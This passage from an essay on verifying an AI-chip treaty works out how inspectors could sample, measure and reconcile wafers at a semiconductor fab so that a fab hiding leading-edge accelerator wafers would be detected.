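Some wafers will be put in the wrong stratum by honest mistake. The US IRS sampled corporate tax returns in the 1980s at rates from 0.35 per cent to 100 per cent, and it expected clerical errors to put some returns in the wrong stratum. Suppose the invented fab mistakenly files one lot of 25 phone-processor wafers in D every month. The node checks would then find at least one of those wafers in about one month in four. A full examination would show that it carried phone processors, so a treaty should require that examination before anyone alleges a violation. Inspectors should also record such errors so that they can tell whether a fab's misfilings have become unusually common. *Impact of Stratum Composition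 Changes on the Accuracy of the Estimates* (Krapavickaitė, 2022) describes how Delden and colleagues used an audit sample, among other evidence, to estimate how often a business register assigns firms to the wrong industry.

### Measurements that can tell nodes apart

Fabs already make most of the necessary measurements. In scatterometry, an instrument shines light on a repeating pattern and works out the pattern's dimensions from the light that comes back. *Hybrid approach to reconstruct nanoscale grating dimensions using scattering and fluorescence* (2024) notes that the method is fast, does not require cutting the wafer and can be accurate to a nanometre. That accuracy is enough to distinguish TSMC's N5 from N7, whose gate pitches differ by 6 nanometres, and easily enough to distinguish either from a 28-nanometre process. In *AI-Powered Next-Generation Technology for Semiconductor Optical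 Metrology*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that optical methods take milliseconds per point. They work for a company that develops optical measuring technology, but *Linking metrology needs to the evolving logic technology roadmap*, from the Belgian research centre imec, also describes scatterometry as non-destructive and high-throughput.

The other common instrument is the critical-dimension scanning electron microscope (CD-SEM), which measures line widths with an electron beam. Xu and colleagues give its resolution as 0.5 to 1 nanometre and criticise its small field of view, typically 10 to 100 square micrometres. This is a serious drawback for engineers looking for rare defects across a whole wafer. It hardly matters for a node check, because even a square of 10 square micrometres fits about 60 gates across at N5's pitch.

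Both instruments work best before metal wiring covers the transistors, because an electron microscope images only the surface and, as Xu and colleagues note, some optical methods perform poorly on metal. Inspectors could therefore check wafers just after the fab patterns the gates. They would have to draw the first sample from a list of wafers that had reached that step, then track those wafers by number through to the final list. Otherwise, they would have to cut into a finished wafer, which probably means losing it.

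The fab's own instruments would be convenient for the node checks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Metrology Strategies For 2nm Processes* says fabs still have plenty of optical tools and CD-SEMs. These tools are too busy to measure everything, and *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) lists throughput and equipment cost among the reasons fabs often do not measure every wafer. But 344 node checks a month is only about 11 a day.

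An operator that controls an instrument can also falsify its readings. Inspectors could bring a reference wafer with patterns of known pitch and measure it at unannounced times, the same way they measure the sampled wafers. They should also choose where on the wafer to measure. Engineers often use scatterometry on small test patterns, but a fab could print a coarse test pattern on a leading-edge wafer. A memory array inside a randomly chosen die is safer to measure because the fab could not coarsen it without spoiling the chip, and it repeats regularly enough for scatterometry.

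Finished wafers are harder to check without damage. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, was able to photograph chips through their backs. Earlier researchers had used a tool costing roughly a million dollars, but Huang used modified digital cameras with exposures of several seconds. The images have a resolution of about a micrometre, which is enough to show memory blocks and other large structures but not individual logic gates, so they would not reveal the gate pitch. They could still show that a wafer declared as microcontrollers had the repeated blocks of an accelerator, if inspectors had the declared layout for comparison. Whole wafers are thicker than most packaged dies and would need more light. The method would fail on chips with power wiring on the back, a design imec expects to become more common.

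Che, Zhang and Li (2024), in *Nanophotonic inspection of deep-subwavelength integrated optoelectronic chips*, used heat from a laser to sharpen an optical microscope's resolution to 80 nanometres and imaged a 45-nanometre processor. In principle, such a microscope could resolve the gates of a 28-nanometre chip but not those of an N7 or N5 chip. If inspectors could not see the gates on an exposed "28-nanometre" wafer, they would have reason to examine it further. The microscope could not distinguish a leading-edge wafer from one in stratum C, because both would look blurred.

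X-rays can pass through a whole wafer, but bright enough sources are scarce. *CMOS Scaling for the 5 nm Node and Beyond* judges that one X-ray method can measure the smallest transistors but is impractical in factories because of this scarcity. Another method, ptychography, reconstructs a chip's interior in three dimensions, but Huang notes that it needs a light source the size of a building. Semiconductor Engineering's *Metrology And Inspection For The Chiplet Era* reports a version that resolves 4 nanometres and records 14,000 resolution elements a second. At that rate, imaging a cube one micrometre wide would take about 19 minutes. Inspectors could use ptychography to settle a dispute over one chip, but not to make hundreds of checks a month.

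### Minimum sampling fractions and simpler strata

Inspectors without a cheap test could set a minimum sampling fraction. Bocci and Beaumont (2006), in *Dealing with the Problem of Combined Reports at the Sampling Design Stage*, tried this in a Canadian survey of employers, partly to limit the damage from stratum jumpers, or units placed in the wrong stratum. When a survey takes very few units from a large stratum, each one represents many others, so a single misplaced unit can distort the estimated total. Bocci and Beaumont tested minimum fractions between 0.1 and 0.6 per cent for one type of stratum and chose 0.3 per cent, though the only appreciable benefit was better control of the weights.

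In the invented fab, a floor of 0.3 per cent would raise the sample in D from 5 to 60 and leave the samples in the other strata unchanged. The table compares this plan with the others, assuming that every test is perfect and that the fab hides 200 leading-edge wafers in C or D.

| Plan | Full examinations | Node checks | Detection in C | Detection in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-weighted only | 281 | 0 | 60% | 5% |
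| Value-weighted with a 0.3% floor | 336 | 0 | 60% | 45% |
| Same fraction everywhere | 573 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Value-weighted with two phases | 281 | 344 | 90% | 90% |

The 0.3 per cent floor is a cheap improvement, but restoring the guarantee would require a floor of 1.145 per cent, which would make the plan proportional allocation. Two-phase sampling costs less than proportional allocation if a node check costs less than about 85 per cent of a full examination, and less than the 0.3 per cent floor if a check costs under 16 per cent of one.

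Inspectors could also use only the boundaries they can confirm by measurement. In the invented fab, that would mean merging A and B, which loses nothing if inspectors have equally good tests for both. The boundaries around C and D, which matter far more, would remain. But a measurable boundary deters false entries only if inspectors measure enough wafers, so this rule works best alongside two-phase sampling.

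### Reconciling starts, exposures and shipments

Totals give a check that does not depend on sampling. The simplest is a balance of silicon:

unfinished wafers at the start of the month + wafers started = finished wafers + scrapped wafers + unfinished wafers at the end

*Integrated Planning of Production and Engineering Activities in Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Ziarnetzky, Mönch and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar balance, without scrap, to plan production. Like any count of wafers, this balance can reveal missing wafers but not mislabelled ones. The OECD similarly notes that the usual measure of fab capacity, wafer starts per month, does not depend on the type of chip, the yield or the die size. It also found that two leading commercial databases do not break capacity down by process technology, so inspectors could not use them to confirm how much of a fab's output was mature.

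Scanner exposures depend on the node, but 200 leading-edge wafers declared in D would raise the extreme-ultraviolet total by only 1 per cent, which rework could explain in any one month. A repeated excess would be stronger evidence. Suppose the discrepancies at an honest fab average zero, with a monthly standard deviation of 1 per cent. If the fab hid 200 wafers every month for a year, the average discrepancy would be about three and a half standard errors above zero. A single hidden batch would not produce this repeated excess.

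A similar idea exists in nuclear safeguards. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* studies plans that test each item and also test the combined difference between declared and measured amounts for all verified items in a stratum. Small differences in the same direction can add up in the combined test.

Inspectors can also compare the declared strata with shipments. If 200 of the 20,000 wafers declared in D were really accelerators, packaging plants that handle mature chips would receive at most 19,800. The fab could explain the shortfall by claiming that the missing wafers broke or failed their final test, so inspectors also have to account for scrap.

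### Test wafers, engineering lots and scrap

Many wafers in a fab are not meant for sale. Some are test wafers, often blank or coated with a single film, which engineers use to check or condition machines. Others belong to engineering lots, which the fab runs to develop products and processes. The four product strata exclude both groups.

Ziarnetzky and colleagues cite studies from 1995 to 2011 which found that engineering lots can use up to 30 per cent of a fab's capacity. If the invented fab's 50,000 wafers a month represented the other 70 per cent, its engineering lots would use enough capacity for about 21,000 more. Zaugg (2008), in *Single Wafer Management for Non Productive Wafers NPW*, puts the number of non-productive wafers at more than half the number of production wafers in progress. Zaugg was selling equipment to manage such wafers, and fabs may have become more efficient since.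 At three months per wafer, the invented fab has about 150,000 production wafers in progress, so this ratio would imply at least 75,000 non-productive wafers, and diverting 200 of those would hardly be noticeable.

Fabs have also tracked these wafers less carefully. Semiconductor Digest's *ISMI targets non-product wafer reduction* (2008) says that staff moved them by hand with minimal tracking, while automated systems followed the production wafers. *Pull system for control and dummy wafers* (2003) explains that most fabs downgrade used test wafers to less demanding jobs and then recycle them. Some go to outside firms that strip and polish them for reuse. A violator could take 200 wafers from this stock, print accelerators on them and report them as worn out, without changing the number of production wafers started.

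Inspectors therefore need at least one separate stratum for these wafers rather than adding them to A or D, because an experimental wafer may have no approved design to compare it with. The test has to establish whether the wafer carries an accelerator, not whether it matches its label.

The value weight depends on how far a wafer travels along its route. According to Ziarnetzky and colleagues, engineering lots for developing a product go through every step, and some are fit for sale. On a leading-edge flow, these should get a weight of 1. If 2,000 such wafers finished each month, the value-weighted plan would take 23 of them. Lots that test a machine may stop at their second visit to the lithography area, too early to carry working chips. Inspectors could confirm at a glance that a wafer stopped this early, because one with several layers of wiring has gone further.

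A permanent number on every wafer would let inspectors follow it from one use to the next. Semiconductor Digest recommends marking test wafers in the same way as production wafers and keeping the number for life, even after an outside firm has polished the surface. The recommendation was meant to save money on silicon.

Scrapped wafers need different treatment because the fab can claim to have destroyed them. A wafer that failed near the end of its route may still have many good dies. A treaty could require the fab to keep all scrap in a sealed store until inspectors had read the number on each wafer, drawn a sample for examination, and watched the fab crush the rest. If a fab had shipped 200 accelerator wafers and declared them scrapped, the store would then be 200 wafers short. The fab could substitute other ruined wafers, but it would need to obtain them and forge their numbers.

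Rework is simpler because a reworked wafer keeps its number and its stratum. But the fab may split a lot to rework only some of its wafers, so the list has to track individual wafers as well as lots.

### Wafers missing from the list

However inspectors allocate their samples among the strata, they will miss any wafer that the fab left off its list. Nuclear safeguards had a similar weakness. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recounts that a system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments greatly strengthened the system afterwards.

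Financial auditors check for incomplete records by picking items in the warehouse and looking for them in the books. Inspectors could likewise pick boxes at random from the factory floor and check that the number on each wafer inside is on the list.

In the invented fab, the 150,000 production wafers in progress fill 6,000 boxes, and 200 unlisted wafers would fill eight more. If inspectors opened 500 random boxes in each of the three months that a lot spends in the fab, they would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of the eight. They would only need to read the wafers' numbers, which is much quicker than examining their circuits. A violator could copy the numbers of listed wafers onto unlisted ones, so inspectors would also have to check that each lot's recorded location matches where they found it.

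Inspectors must choose the boxes at random from everything on the site, including storage and engineering areas. If the operator brings the boxes to the inspectors, it can leave out the eight that matter. Cameras at the exits would provide a second check, since unlisted wafers have to leave eventually.

### Changes in the product mix

Orders change from month to month, so the strata change in size. Business surveys have the same difficulty with companies that grow, merge or switch industry. Krapavickaitė simulated companies that changed stratum after the sample was selected but before the data were collected, and found that even rare changes had a large effect on the accuracy of the estimates.

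The treaty should therefore fix sampling fractions rather than sample sizes. Suppose phone-processor orders rise and the hypothetical fab makes 21,000 wafers in stratum B and 14,000 in D. If inspectors still took 172 wafers from B, their chance of finding at least one of 200 hidden there would fall from 90 to 81 per cent. To keep the original fractions, they would need 241 wafers from B and 349 in total. If they could examine only 281, they could cut every sampling fraction by the same proportion and guarantee about an 84 per cent chance of detection in each stratum.

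The fab could also change a wafer's declared product during production. Each design has its own masks, so a lot normally can't become a different product after its first patterned layer, unless the two designs share their lower layers and differ in the wiring above. Inspectors could ask the fab to declare each lot's product when the lot starts and when it finishes. An unexplained change would be a good reason to examine the lot, especially if the change moved it to a stratum with a lower weight.

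### Publishing the plan

A treaty body using the value-weighted plan does not need to keep its strata and sampling fractions secret, because the plan's guarantee already assumes that a violator knows them. But without node checks, a violator who read the published plan would put wafers in D, where only five face inspection. With enough node checks in C and D, the guarantee holds even if the plan is public.

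A plan that moves inspections in response to a tip loses its advantage once the fab knows about the plan. Publishing the standard sampling fractions while keeping any extra samples secret would preserve both the guarantee and the usefulness of the tip.

When inspectors cannot make all the node checks they need, making fewer checks every month works better than making the full number in randomly chosen months. Suppose they can make only half the checks they need in D. If they make all 229 in a randomly chosen half of the months, a fab that hides 200 leading-edge wafers there in one month has about a 47 per cent chance of being caught. Making about 115 checks every month takes the same effort and raises the chance to 68 per cent. *Allocation of inspection resources for international safeguards* (1987), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposed randomising the quality and frequency of nuclear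 inspections when resources are limited. That approach makes more sense for a test that inspectors cannot usefully divide, such as a session at an X-ray source.

The fab and the inspectors could each commit to a secret number in advance, then combine the two numbers to select wafers at random. Neither side could then steer the choice, and anyone could check afterwards that the inspectors had followed the published fractions.
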